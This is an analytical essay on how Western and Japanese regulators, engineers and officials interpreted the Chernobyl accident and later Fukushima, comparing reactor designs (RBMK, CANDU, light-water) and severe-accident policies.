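Snell and Howieson, two engineers at Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the company that designs Canada's reactors, wrote one of the clearest accounts of the accident, *Chernobyl* (1991). The operators began reducing power early on 25 April 1986 for a turbine test. They had reached half power by early afternoon, when the electricity dispatcher refused to let them go lower because customers needed the supply. They had to wait until after eleven that night to continue.

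Half an hour after midnight the power fell to about 1 per cent, far too low for the test. INSAG-1 attributed the fall to an operator's mistake, but later Soviet investigators could not establish the cause. A sudden drop in power causes a build-up of xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons and lowers the power further. The operators withdrew almost all the control rods to counteract the xenon, and got the reactor back to about 7 per cent, or 200 megawatts of heat, compared with the 700 planned for the test. This left the equivalent of only six to eight rods in the core, below the minimum of 15.

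The operators also had all eight main pumps running, so the core was full of water that was close to boiling but contained hardly any steam. Nearly all of the void effect was still to come. The operators did not know that withdrawing the rods had made the void coefficient more strongly positive.

At 1.23 a.m. the operators cut off the steam to the turbine and the test began. Four of the pumps drew their power from that turbine and slowed as it ran down. The water moved more slowly over the fuel and began to boil. The steam added reactivity, the power rose, and the extra heat made more steam. Thirty-six seconds into the test, an operator pressed the button that drove in all the control rods.

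This should have stopped the reaction. But most of the rods had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part, to keep water out of the channel when the absorber was withdrawn. When a rod was all the way up, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the channel. Graphite, which hardly absorbs neutrons, replaced water, which does absorb them, in the part of the core that was probably producing most of the power. For the first few seconds the emergency shutdown therefore added reactivity, an effect engineers call a positive scram.

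The control rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way into the core. Within about four seconds, the power may have reached a hundred times the reactor's full output. The fuel broke up, and steam burst the tubes that held it. The pressure then lifted the 2,000-tonne cover, which tore open all the remaining tubes. The designers had made the space around the core strong enough to withstand only two tubes bursting at once.

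Nobody knows for certain what set off the final surge. INSAG thought the rods were probably decisive, while analysts at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States calculated that the rods had contributed little and that steam was enough to cause it. The panel doubted that the answer mattered, since either fault could have destroyed the reactor. Either explanation supports the claim that the reactor was different, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff found neither a void effect of that size nor any significant risk of a positive scram in American power reactors.

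### Operators, designers and regulators

In 1986, INSAG relied on the Soviet delegation's explanation, which it found plausible, and did not look for another. The panel's report, INSAG-1, therefore emphasized the rules that the operators had broken, although the panel warned that the report was unlikely to be right in every detail. For the 1992 revision, the panel re-examined those violations, drawing on two later Soviet inquiries.

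Several of the alleged violations were not violations. No rule forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts; INSAG had taken this supposed rule from remarks Soviet experts made in the week after the Vienna meeting. No document forbade running eight pumps together, though the flow through some of them was too high. The chief engineer had approved switching off the emergency cooling system. At low power, the procedures required operators to block the signal that shut the reactor down when both turbines stopped. INSAG-1 had said that this signal would have saved the reactor. INSAG-7 withdrew that claim and noted that an automatic shutdown might just have destroyed the reactor a little sooner.

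The operators had withdrawn too many rods, but the computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. They had also learned to think of the limit as a way to keep the power even across the core, and did not know that the emergency shutdown depended on it. INSAG still called their critical actions "most ill judged", and was harshest about their decision to change the test on the spot when the reactor was not in the planned state. Anatoly Dyatlov, the senior engineer on duty, rejected even that criticism and attributed the accident entirely to the design in *How it was* (Dyatlov, 1991). He had an obvious reason to do so, having served four years in prison for the accident, but INSAG-7 supported him on several of the supposed violations.

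The panel also harshly criticized people outside the control room. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had noticed the positive scram in 1983. The RBMK's chief designer told the other plants and said he would change the rods, but he did not. An accident at Leningrad in 1975 had revealed major weaknesses in the same type of reactor, but the staff at Chernobyl never learned its cause. Regulators had approved the RBMK although it failed to meet many of the Soviet Union's own requirements, and they were too weak to resist pressure for production. INSAG concluded that safety culture, a term it had coined in its first report, was deficient throughout the Soviet nuclear industry.

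These corrections weaken the Western case against the Soviet staff but strengthen the case against the reactor. Lord Marshall and Viscount Davidson blamed the staff for ignoring the rules, but some of those rules did not exist, which neither man could have known in 1986. Their criticism of the reactor was more accurate than they knew. The Soviet delegation had not explained the fault in the rods at Vienna, and Canadian and American analysts had to work it out afterwards.

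It is harder to say whether the findings about regulators and designers set Chernobyl apart. They count against the Soviet Union, but ignored warnings and pressure for production have nothing to do with the reactor's graphite design. INSAG-7 describes Soviet institutions without comparing them with those of other countries, so it is not evidence that these failings were uniquely Soviet.

### Canada's awkward reactor

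Canada's CANDU reactors share one of the RBMK's faults, a positive void coefficient, so "Western" is not a fair name for the difference. In *CANDU Void Reactivity*, a set of teaching slides, Rouben (2005) calls this coefficient "one of the best-known facts (and criticisms) about CANDU". The reactors use heavy water both to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons, but in two separate circuits, so if the coolant boils away, the water that slows the neutrons stays in place. Emptying the whole core of coolant would add 1.0 to 1.2 per cent to reactivity in normal running, and 1.5 to 1.8 per cent with fresh fuel.

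The table compares these figures with those for the other reactor types. The entries for British reactors are based partly on what ministers and peers told Parliament in 1986.

| | RBMK in 1986 | Light-water | British gas-cooled | CANDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of losing coolant on reactivity | Adds up to about 2.5 per cent | Usually subtracts; within operating limits, adds at most about 0.5 per cent | No boiling, because the coolant is already a gas | Adds 1.0 to 1.8 per cent |
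| Emergency shutdown | Rods fully in after 18 seconds | Rods fully in after 2 to 4 seconds | By one peer's account, operators have minutes or hours to act | Either of two systems cuts power to a tenth in under 2 seconds |
| Containment | Partial, with none above the core | Full | No secondary containment | Full |

Snell and Howieson described the void effect in a CANDU as "much smaller" than in an RBMK. On these figures, it is about half as large in normal operation but still about twice β. Canadian engineers therefore had to explain why a reactor that shared the RBMK's most notorious property was safe.

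They relied mainly on the shutdown systems. A CANDU has two, and neither is used for ordinary control. One drives 28 rods into the core with springs, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid into the moderator through more than 200 nozzles. Each has its own detectors and can stop the reactor by itself, whatever state the operators have left it in. The RBMK used the same set of rods for control and for emergencies, so operating the reactor badly could disable its emergency shutdown. Howieson and Snell (1987), in *Chernobyl*, an earlier and more technical report, ranked the ability to shut down as the most important aspect of the design, followed by containment and then by how the void effect varied with the state of the reactor.

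Canadian designers kept shutdown systems separate from control systems because of the NRX accident in 1952, when operators disabled the shutdown rods by mistake and could not stop a rise in power in time to save the core. The oldest CANDU units at Pickering, near Toronto, could be shut down by inserting rods or quickly draining the moderator, but these two mechanisms were less independent of each other than those in later plants.

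Snell and Howieson also argued that a negative coefficient does not by itself make a reactor safe. If the steam valves of a boiling-water reactor close by mistake, the pressure rises and squeezes the bubbles, liquid water returns to the core and the power goes up. Power can therefore surge in any reactor, and a large coefficient of either sign makes the surge harder to stop. They were right, and their argument is a fair answer to anyone who judges a reactor by a single number.

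AECL's reassurance is less convincing because the company was selling the reactors. Its 1996 flyer, *Why a Chernobyl-type accident cannot happen in CANDU reactors*, directs readers who want more information to its marketing and sales office. Canadian specialists were blunter when writing for one another. Meneley and Muzumdar's *Power Reactor Safety Comparison* calls the positive coefficient an "undesirable characteristic" for which other systems compensate. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, a witness told Canadian MPs in one sentence that a newer design with a negative coefficient would increase safety and that it would be no safer than the existing one.

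The margin for error is also narrow. According to Rouben, a break in a large pipe would add 0.4 to 0.6 per cent in the first second, so the shutdown systems must act within a fraction of a second. Defenders of the design reply on the *Safety and Liability* page of the Canadian website nuclearfaq.ca that at worst only half the core would lose its coolant. They add that neutrons take longer to slow down in heavy water, so a surge would build up more slowly than in a light-water reactor.

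Gerry Frappier, an official of the country's regulator, went further in the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Positive Void Coefficient of Reactivity and CANDUs* (2015). He said that the public would be safe even if shutdown failed, because damage to the core would itself stop the reaction. This argument is weak because Soviet experts believed that the break-up of the core also ended the power surge at Chernobyl. If a CANDU did better, it would be because the surge was smaller and the containment held.

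The Canadian case changes the grounds for calling the Chernobyl reactor different, but it does not refute the claim. The void coefficient did not divide East from West, since the Soviet Union's own pressurised-water reactors resembled American ones. The RBMK differed because it combined a large power surge, a slow shutdown that could make the surge worse, and no containment above the core. A light-water reactor avoids such a surge mostly by its physics, while a CANDU depends more on equipment that has to work within a second or two, and only tests and inspections can show that it will.

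### The same accident, or one as bad

The remaining questions are whether this accident could happen at home and whether a different but equally bad one could. Ministers had tended to answer the two together.

The claim that this accident could not happen was largely sound. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff concluded that basic design differences ruled out a Chernobyl-type surge in an American light-water reactor. But this conclusion applied to reactors within their operating limits, and the Chernobyl reactor was well outside its own. Beyond those limits, the staff could think of other ways to add a lot of reactivity. For example, if a pipe broke in a pressurised-water reactor and the emergency pumps injected water without boron, the gain in reactivity could be as much as 10 per cent, four times the figure for Chernobyl.

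Plants check the boron every week for this reason, and the staff judged all such events very improbable because each needed several separate failures. They recommended testing those judgements with probabilistic methods, and noted that existing risk assessments had barely covered low power, the condition in which Chernobyl exploded. So the staff could rule out the Soviet route to a runaway reaction on physical grounds, but could rule out the others only by estimating their probability. They also mentioned a destructive surge in an American reactor, SL-1, a small test reactor in Idaho with quite different fuel.

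The claim that no comparable release was possible had much less support. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff wrote that releases from American plants "could be as severe" as the one at Chernobyl. They considered the amount released there comparable to their own worst cases, in which the core melts and the containment fails early or radioactive material bypasses it. They expected many accidents to release far less, and most to give hours of warning, whereas Chernobyl gave none. These advantages depend on the containment and on how fast the accident unfolds. A meltdown also does not require a positive void coefficient, since decay heat is enough to cause one.

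The NRC limited its follow-up programme to issues with a "direct, clear, and substantial" relationship to the events at Chernobyl, and left other work on severe accidents to its ordinary procedures. This was a reasonable way to avoid duplicating research, but it meant that more general dangers counted less as lessons of Chernobyl. Four of the subjects the staff left open in 1989 had little to do with the RBMK.

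One was hydrogen, an explosive gas produced when overheated fuel rods react with steam. After Three Mile Island, the commission had made operators fill the smaller boiling-water containments with nitrogen so that hydrogen could not burn there. Some other plants had igniters to burn it off in small amounts. Researchers were still studying how much hydrogen a broken-up core would produce.

The strength of the containments was uncertain too. Engineers had designed them for the pressure from a broken pipe, not from a melting core. Studies suggested they could survive two and a half to three times the design pressure, but the staff also reported a "perception" that General Electric's boiling-water containments would probably not survive a core melt. Detailed assessments existed for only a few plants. The staff nevertheless concluded that no new programmes were needed after Chernobyl, because the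 existing ones would deal with the question.

Filtered venting was a possible remedy. Operators would open a valve before the pressure broke the containment and pass the gas through a filter that caught most of the long-lived radioactive material. Sweden and France were already adopting it, but the United States left venting to each electricity company as a last resort and had no guidelines for pressurised-water reactors.

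The last subject was sites with several reactors. At Chernobyl, radioactive gas and smoke reached the other three units, partly through a shared ventilation system, and burning debris threatened to spread the fire to the reactor next door. Many American plants shared buildings and equipment in similar ways. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff expected control rooms to protect the people inside, but workers might eventually have to enter contaminated areas elsewhere to keep the undamaged reactors safe, as they did at Fukushima in 2011. The staff recommended that reactors at new plants not share the systems needed to shut each one down. The commission had once intended to examine whether control rooms at existing plants would remain habitable in a severe accident, but by 1989 it had given that work a low priority and had no plan to begin.

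## Did countries that disowned Chernobyl still learn from it?

Japan disowned Chernobyl in much the same terms as Britain and the United States did, and 25 years later three of its own reactors melted down. If publicly claiming to be different stops a country from learning in private, the effect should be visible in Japan.

### What Japan concluded in 1987

The chairman of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which advised the government, issued a statement four days after the explosion. The online Japanese nuclear encyclopaedia ATOMICA reproduces it in *チェルノブイル原子力発電所の事故についての原子力安全委員会委員長談話* (1998). He said that the causes were still unclear, but that the Soviet Union had developed this type of reactor by itself and that its structure differed from that of Japan's reactors. Like the British minister Alastair Goodlad three weeks later, he claimed a difference before he could know whether it had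 caused the accident. He also promised to consider whether Japan's own rules needed to change, and in May the commission appointed a committee to do this.

The committee reported on 28 May 1987. According to ATOMICA's summary, *チェルノブイル原子力発電所事故特別報告書の概要* (1998), the committee found it extremely hard to imagine a similar accident in Japan. It saw no need to change the safety rules urgently or to change the emergency arrangements at all, and concluded that Japan's efforts since Three Mile Island had been basically right. Japan's verdict was not unusual, since the NRC's staff said almost the same about American rules two years later.

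In the same report that disowned the accident, the committee listed seven matters that Japan should take to heart. It wanted plant operators to know how to cope with an accident that went beyond the design basis, and it warned them not to grow complacent about their good operating record. It also wanted more research on severe accidents and emergency plans that would work better in practice. In 2011, Fukushima Daiichi lacked much of what the committee had asked for.

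Japan appeared willing to learn. In May 1986 the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Complacency on Nuclear Safety* urged Americans to follow the example of Japan, Sweden and West Germany, which were making reactors safer at reasonable cost under stiffer rules. That year the Japanese authorities also drew up a programme of safety improvements called "Safety 21", according to the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*.

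### Severe-accident measures become voluntary

On 28 May 1992, five years to the day after the Chernobyl report, the Nuclear Safety Commission strongly recommended that electricity companies prepare for severe accidents by finding ways to cool the core if the normal safety systems failed, and to limit the damage if it melted anyway. But it left these measures voluntary. In its decision, quoted in the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), the commission said existing rules already made severe accidents so unlikely that they "could not occur from an engineering viewpoint".

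The commission based this on probabilistic risk assessment, not on any comparison with Chernobyl. The assessments covered equipment failures and human errors inside the plant, but not earthquakes, tsunamis, fires or floods. In November 2010, four months before the oldest reactor at Fukushima Daiichi melted down, the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), reported that the reactor's core would suffer damage about once in 26 million years. This rate was at least a hundred times lower than the world average for similar reactors, and the IAEA thought somebody should have asked why.

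The companies acted on the recommendation but did not finish until February 2002. At Fukushima Daiichi, TEPCO arranged to pump fire-fighting water into the reactors, draw electricity from a neighbouring reactor, and release gas through a strengthened vent before pressure broke the containment. The industry estimated that such measures made containment failure about 18 times less likely in reactors like the oldest one at the site. All the procedures assumed that the plant would have electricity, or could quickly get it from a neighbouring reactor, and that batteries would keep the instruments working.

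Japanese regulators had considered station blackouts, in which a plant loses alternating current from both the grid and its emergency generators. The commission's design guide required plants to survive a short blackout, but an official commentary said that designers need not consider a long one, because somebody would soon repair a power line or a generator. *Proposal Strategy and Policy on Nuclear Safety for No-More Severe Accidents* (Committee on Prevention of Severe Accidents at Nuclear Power Plants, 2021) argues that this helps explain why Fukushima Daiichi had no measures against losing all power. When the commission reviewed the rule in the early 1990s, it involved the electricity companies heavily. TEPCO and another company objected that putting blackouts into the design guide would be "going too far", and the guide stayed the same until 2011.

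An IAEA team that reviewed Japanese regulation in June 2007 pointed out the larger gap. No law covered accidents beyond the design basis, because the authorities considered preventive measures sufficient. The team suggested a more systematic approach, but it could only advise, since IAEA standards do not bind member states. Japan treated them as a reference, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*. Officials discussed new rules several times, including shortly before the Fukushima accident, but took no effective action.

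### The belief in absolute safety

After the Fukushima accident, Japan's parliament appointed the first independent commission of inquiry in its history. APLN's *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima* (2020) recounts that the commission, NAIIC (2012), found that the electricity companies had "captured" their regulators. The commission also found that officials at the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, the main regulator from 2001, saw no need to plan for a release large enough to require protecting the public. The IAEA's Director General, Yukiya Amano, wrote in 2015 that people in Japan had widely assumed their plants were so safe that an accident on this scale was "simply unthinkable". He said that operators accepted this assumption and that neither regulators nor the government challenged it.

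At least one government body had challenged this belief, so Amano was not quite right that none had. In September 1999, workers at a uranium-processing plant in Tokaimura accidentally started a chain reaction while mixing uranium in a bucket, and two of them died. The Japan Times (1999) reported that a task force of the Nuclear Safety Commission told the country that December to drop the myth that nuclear power was "absolutely safe". But the commission did not withdraw its own 1992 decision, which said that severe accidents could not occur from an engineering viewpoint.

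The belief that an accident was very unlikely was also older than Chernobyl. According to the IAEA, Japanese officials had been telling the public this ever since they first looked for places to build reactors. They could not easily take it back, because any new precaution might look like an admission that the plants had been unsafe. When advisers proposed a zone around each plant from which residents would evacuate at once in an accident, the safety agency resisted, partly because it had already told citizens that a major accident would not happen.

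Something similar happened in Niigata, on the west coast, where an earthquake had damaged TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in July 2007. The prefecture considered an emergency drill that combined an earthquake with a nuclear accident. The safety agency replied that such a combination was extremely unlikely, and other officials worried that the public would form "the mistaken view" that natural disasters could cause nuclear emergencies. The prefecture held the drill with heavy snow instead of an earthquake.

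TEPCO later admitted to the same fear. It said that if it had announced that a tsunami might exceed its assumptions, people would have demanded perfect protection and the plant would have had to shut down until that protection was ready. TEPCO had some incentive to blame public expectations for its failure, and the IAEA warns that such patterns look clearer in hindsight. But officials in the Niigata discussions reasoned the same way before the accident.

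So public reassurance did hold back learning in Japan, but the harmful claim was that no serious accident could happen, not that Japanese reactors differed from Soviet ones. A regulator can say that Soviet reactors have a fault Japanese ones lack and still order better vents or longer-lasting batteries, but a regulator who has ruled out serious accidents has to explain why such equipment is needed. Harold Denton of the NRC avoided this problem in 1987 by saying that Chernobyl could not recur in America but that severe accidents could happen there.

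### Would fuller lessons have prevented Fukushima?

The Fukushima Daiichi plant kept most of its emergency generators, switchgear and batteries low in the buildings, where the tsunami flooded them. Chernobyl did not involve a flood, so nobody could have learned from it to move this equipment or put it behind watertight doors. The Soviet turbine test did concern a loss of outside electricity, as the Japanese committee noted in 1987, but only for the seconds before the generators started. At Fukushima, the generators failed and the operators went without power for days. Other countries had adopted rules on station blackouts for their own reasons, though the IAEA notes that none had planned for one this long.

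Chernobyl was more relevant to sites with several reactors, since the accident had also endangered the neighbouring reactors. TEPCO's plan to borrow electricity from a neighbouring reactor did not allow for one event disabling all the reactors. The Japanese committee had examined the safety of such sites in 1987 and found nothing that needed changing. It should have looked harder, but so should regulators in most other countries, who had never required companies to plan for accidents at several reactors at once.

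Japan most clearly failed to learn from Chernobyl in its emergency planning. The 1987 committee called Chernobyl the first accident anywhere to require large-scale emergency measures, and recommended better communications, training and public education. But it could not imagine a similar accident in Japan, so it saw no reason to change the area that the plans covered. After the Tokaimura accident, a new law required an off-site emergency centre in every prefecture with nuclear plants. Fukushima's centre lost its normal and backup power in 2011, and the staff had to leave because the building had inadequate protection against radiation. The Diet's commission found that only 10 to 15 per cent of residents near the plant had received evacuation training, and that officials had told fewer than 10 per cent that an accident was possible. Better plans could have made the evacuation less chaotic,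 although they would not have stopped the meltdowns.

Learning from Chernobyl might also have prevented the Fukushima meltdowns indirectly. If Japan had turned the committee's advice on accidents beyond the design basis into law, regulators might have required companies to assess floods and earthquakes as well as broken pumps. The IAEA concluded that a fuller assessment would have revealed how vulnerable the plant was to flooding, and that correcting its weaknesses "may have prevented core damage". But even if a regulator had required the study, it might have accepted too low an estimate of the tsunami, or the company might have delayed the work. The NRC compared the American and Japanese rules in force before 2011 and cautioned against assuming that American regulation would have completely prevented the accident.

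Japan's response to Three Mile Island is further evidence that its claim that Chernobyl was different was not the main obstacle to learning from it. Three Mile Island showed that the core of a light-water reactor, like Japan's own, could melt. Japan accepted that warning and strengthened its safety measures in 1980, but still left severe-accident measures voluntary in 1992. Treating Chernobyl as equally relevant might have added urgency, but Japanese officials would still have believed their own low estimates of risk.

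### Learning without conceding

Other countries also disowned Chernobyl but still changed some of their practices. They agreed most quickly on measures that did not require them to admit anything about their own reactors.

In September 1986 the IAEA's member states held a special session in Vienna. The agency circulated the experts' report on the accident for the session in *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The member states adopted two conventions. One requires a country to notify others of an accident that could send harmful amounts of radioactive material across its borders, and the other governs how countries ask for and provide help. Japan joined both in 1987. A government that thought its own reactors perfectly safe still had good reason to sign, because it would want a warning if a neighbour's reactor failed.

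Nuclear plant operators from the East and the West founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in Moscow in May 1989. Its members inspect one another's plants and share reports of faults. Lord Marshall became its first chairman, although he had denied that Chernobyl held any narrow technical lesson for the West. But the association could help only plants whose operators asked for its inspectors, and TEPCO never invited them to Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO also never invited the IAEA's operational safety teams there, although they visited four other Japanese plants between 1988 and 2009, including another TEPCO plant.

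Filtered vents cost more and were a greater admission of risk at home, because a company that buys one accepts that its reactor's core might melt and that the containment might then burst. Sweden, France, West Germany, Switzerland and Finland began fitting them in the 1980s. France did so even though Pierre Tanguy, of its state electricity company, had said the lessons of Chernobyl were specific to the Soviet reactor type.

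Switzerland generally required a vent to release steam as fast as decay heat equal to 1 per cent of the reactor's full thermal power could produce it, according to Prohaska's *Containment Filtered Venting*. In a reactor that generates 3,000 megawatts of heat, this would be 30 megawatts, enough to boil away about 14 kilograms of water every second. The designers were therefore preparing for an accident in which the chain reaction had stopped but normal cooling had failed, as happened at Fukushima, not for a runaway reaction like the one at Chernobyl.

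These vents are only partly evidence of learning from Chernobyl. Sweden's first, built in response to Three Mile Island, was working at Barsebäck in 1985, the year before the Chernobyl accident. After Fukushima, Swiss regulators found that the vents at two plants, Gösgen and Leibstadt, were more vulnerable to earthquakes than the containments they were supposed to protect, according to Nuclear Engineering International. An earthquake might have disabled a vent just when it was needed. Leibstadt planned to make its vent withstand ground shaking more than twice as strong.

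In the United States, the NRC staff set out a modest follow-up programme in March 1989, covering six areas: operating procedures, surges in reactor power, containments, the size of emergency planning zones, the way an explosion scatters radioactive material, and graphite reactors. Most of these subjects were already under study. The Americans were learning more than the programme suggests, because it left out most severe-accident questions. During the 1990s American companies examined each plant for weaknesses, including its exposure to external events such as earthquakes and floods, and wrote guidance for operators to use once a reactor core had begun to melt.

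### What separated the countries

Almost every country with nuclear power disowned Chernobyl, so disowning it cannot explain why some prepared better than others. France and Japan made similar claims about Soviet reactors, but France fitted filters to its reactors' vents and Japan did not.

Post-accident inquiries emphasised that Japan's severe-accident measures were voluntary, which mattered because regulators had no legal basis for ordering older plants to meet newer standards. But American companies also wrote their severe-accident guidance voluntarily, and the United States did not require filtered vents either. The Japanese Committee on Prevention of Severe Accidents thought that Japan's regulations had lagged behind the rest of the world, but that its practices had not necessarily done so.

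The countries differed more clearly in whether they kept revising their precautions. The American owners of boiling-water reactors issued improved guidance in March 2001, with new advice on melting cores and hydrogen. TEPCO belonged to the owners' group and had a copy, but did not adopt the improvements at its plants, partly because it thought its existing procedures were good enough. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission last amended its severe-accident guidance in 1997. After companies completed the measures it recommended, they estimated an even lower risk. The IAEA thought this had added to their confidence, which in effect became a reason not to make further improvements.

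Japan learned faster from its own accidents. After Tokaimura, the government passed an emergency law within three months and increased the Nuclear Safety Commission's staff from 20 to 92. After the 2007 earthquake at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO built earthquake-resistant emergency centres at its nuclear sites and bought fire engines. In 2011 the staff at Fukushima Daiichi directed their response from one of these centres and used the fire engines to pump water into the reactors. But TEPCO had prepared for another earthquake like the one in 2007, and had no plan for a tsunami higher than the plant was designed to withstand.

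## How did Fukushima come to be seen as a Japanese failure?

After Chernobyl, Western officials could blame a Soviet reactor in a Soviet state, but they could not draw a similar contrast in March 2011. Japan was a rich democracy with a free press, and Fukushima Daiichi's light-water reactors were an American design, General Electric's Mark I. Downer points out that the Japanese also had a first-class reputation for managing complicated technology. The title of a comment article in The Washington Post was a question about who could build a completely safe reactor if the "competent and technologically brilliant Japanese" could not.

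Foreigners had blamed Chernobyl on Soviet design, but they explained Fukushima in five other ways. Two of these explanations, an extreme tsunami and an old reactor, were available within days. The other three blamed a regulator captured by the industry, a dishonest operator and Japanese culture, and foreigners could often quote Japanese sources to support them.

### The wave and the old reactor

Sir David King, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, told reporters soon after the accident that the tsunami was "an extremely unlikely event" and that all the nuclear plants it hit had "acted as they were meant to, including Fukushima", according to Downer. King combined the relevance defence with the interpretive defence, but the interpretive defence is hard to reconcile with the meltdown of three reactor cores.

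The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, suggested that Fukushima "could actually be considered a 'success'", because the plant's designers had not considered a natural disaster on that scale. This is a clear example of the interpretive defence. But the society also used the redemption defence, promising that the industry would learn from the event and "redesign our facilities as needed". That promise is hard to reconcile with calling Fukushima a success.

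Other commentators blamed the reactors' age. George Monbiot, a columnist for The Guardian, called Fukushima Daiichi "a crappy old plant with inadequate safety features". He pointed out that the newer Fukushima Daini plant nearby had survived the tsunami. He said that using the accident to argue against modern reactors was like using the Hindenburg disaster to argue against modern air travel. A report for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences said that the reactors lacked the safety improvements of later designs.

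This relevance defence separated generations of reactor rather than countries. It suited Britain, which had no reactors of this type and wanted to build new reactors, and it suited companies with new reactors to sell. Areva, the French manufacturer, told a British regulator that its new model, the EPR, would suffer core damage about once in 1.6 million years, and called the chance of a core melting "infinitesimal". TEPCO's estimate for the oldest reactor at Fukushima Daiichi was once in 26 million years. Taken at face value, the two figures would make that reactor sixteen times safer than the EPR, though the calculations may not have covered the same dangers.

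King and Monbiot also argued that the accident had done little harm. King said that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had died from radiation. Monbiot wrote that nuclear power had been through "one of the harshest of possible tests" with only a small impact on people and the planet. In *Fukushima and the institutional invisibility of nuclear disaster*, Downer treats this as a separate argument, that such accidents are tolerable, and disputes the health figures behind it. The argument does not disown the accident, because Monbiot treated Fukushima as favourable evidence about nuclear power in general. His two arguments are compatible, since if a bad old plant did little harm in an extreme disaster, a better one should do less.

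### The British emails

On 13 March 2011, two days after the tsunami, an official in Britain's Department for Business, Innovation and Skills emailed several nuclear companies and their trade association. *Revealed* (Edwards, 2011) described the correspondence after the government released more than 80 emails under freedom of information law. The official feared that the accident could "set the nuclear industry back globally" and wrote of opponents of nuclear power, "We need to occupy the territory and hold it." The official told the companies that any comments they sent could go into ministers' briefs and government statements, because "we need to all be working from the same material."

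The official told Areva that opponents were already "blurring this all into Chernobyl", and said, "We need to quash any stories trying to compare this to Chernobyl." The official wanted to separate a Japanese plant from Chernobyl, as British ministers had tried to do for their own reactors in 1986, because people now compared other disasters to Chernobyl.

The emails also set out what the companies and the government should say. The official claimed that the radiation released was under control, that "the reactor has been protected", and that the dramatic events on television were "all part of the safety processes of this 1960's reactor". The last phrase combines the interpretive and relevance defences rather awkwardly, since the official was praising the plant for working as designed while hinting that the design was outdated.

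Two major explosions at the site were still to come. Japan at first rated the accident at level four on the international scale, which means local consequences, but a month later raised it to level seven, the same as Chernobyl. Level seven is the top of the scale, so two accidents with that rating can still differ in size, but the shared rating made the comparison reasonable to discuss. By the time Japan raised the rating, Britain and France had advised their citizens to leave Tokyo.

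More senior officials were also in touch with the industry. Mark Higson, the head of the government's Office for Nuclear Development, asked EDF, the French-owned company that ran most of Britain's reactors, to welcome a safety review the energy secretary was about to announce. He doubted EDF would be wise to call for a review by itself, because this "might set off a bidding war". On 7 April his office invited companies to discuss "a joint communications and engagement strategy" for keeping public confidence in nuclear power. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, the safety watchdog, privately cleared the text of an announcement about Fukushima and new reactors with industry representatives before issuing it on 5 April.

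A spokesman for the business and energy departments replied that it was appropriate to share information with the operators of nuclear sites during unprecedented events. He said ministers had refused to rush to judgement and had asked the chief nuclear inspector, Mike Weightman, for an evidence-based report. A source at the energy department added that a junior official with no responsibility for nuclear policy had written the 13 March emails, and that the official's views were "irrelevant to ministers' decisions".

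The second answer is partly fair, since the emails do not establish that any minister adopted the official's lines. But Higson was not junior, and the regulator was supposed to be independent. The emails are better evidence of a shared effort to reassure the public than of deceit. In private, the official made the same optimistic claims to the companies that the public was meant to hear, which suggests that the official believed them.

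Westinghouse, an American manufacturer, was franker in private, admitting that its new AP1000 reactor "was not designed for earthquakes" as large as Japan's and would need changes before it could be built in Japan or California. Britain does not have such earthquakes, so this was no objection to building one there, but it shows that a modern reactor was not automatically safe from what had destroyed an old one.

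Tom Burke, a former environmental adviser to the British government, said that British officials were repeating Japan's mistakes. "They are too close to industry," he complained, "concealing problems, rather than revealing and dealing with them." He was accusing them of the same collusion with nuclear companies that many people would soon present as the peculiarly Japanese cause of the accident.

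### The American talking points

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission could not easily blame the accident on old reactors, because it regulated several like those at Fukushima. Its officials instead cited geography, strict rules and extra equipment to distinguish American plants from Fukushima.

The NRC's press officers began reassuring the public before they knew there was a nuclear accident. At 8.30 on the morning of 11 March, when her colleagues were thinking about a tsunami on its way to California, Holly Harrington of the public affairs office emailed them some "generic seismic talking points" (NRC 2011). One was that even plants outside earthquake zones were "designed for safety in the event of such a natural disaster". An hour later another press officer sent out more talking points, with a reminder that the chairman wanted to keep the public informed but "NOT to get in front of our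 Japanese counterparts" on events in Japan.

NRC staff repeated Harrington's sentence almost unchanged in "Can It Happen Here?", a public information sheet in the agency's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Japan Nuclear Crisis*. They wrote that the crisis came from "a combination of highly unlikely natural disasters" and that a similar event was highly unlikely in the United States. They said the crisis had not changed their opinion of American plants. They also quoted President Obama, who said on 17 March that American plants had "undergone exhaustive study" but that the country had a responsibility to learn from Japan. He had asked the commission for a comprehensive review.

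Obama and the NRC staff used the relevance defence and the redemption defence together. The two are compatible, since a person can be confident and still check, but they expressed their confidence before the reviews took place. On 21 March, staff told the commissioners that they had "a high degree of confidence" in existing safeguards and, at the same meeting, recommended short-term and long-term reviews, according to a CNN report in a press digest kept by the NRC.

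The commission's communications chiefs later described this as deliberate policy. In *Nuclear Crisis Communications*, a conference paper subtitled "The Plan Worked", Brenner, Harrington and Schmidt (2012) listed their main goals during the crisis. The first included stressing that a combination of factors made a similar tragedy in America "extremely unlikely, if not impossible", and the second was to promise that the commission would study the accident and make any corrections warranted. They also recalled that they could offer no insight into its cause, and referred reporters who asked to outside bodies such as the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group.

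Like British ministers in 1986, they were ruling out a repeat before they could explain the original accident. They had good reason to rule out a tsunami that large. Such waves usually start where one of the earth's plates slides under another, and the mainland United States has only one such zone nearby, off the northern part of the west coast, where there are no coastal nuclear plants. But "a similar tragedy" covers much more than a tsunami, because rivers, burst dams and hurricanes can also flood generators.

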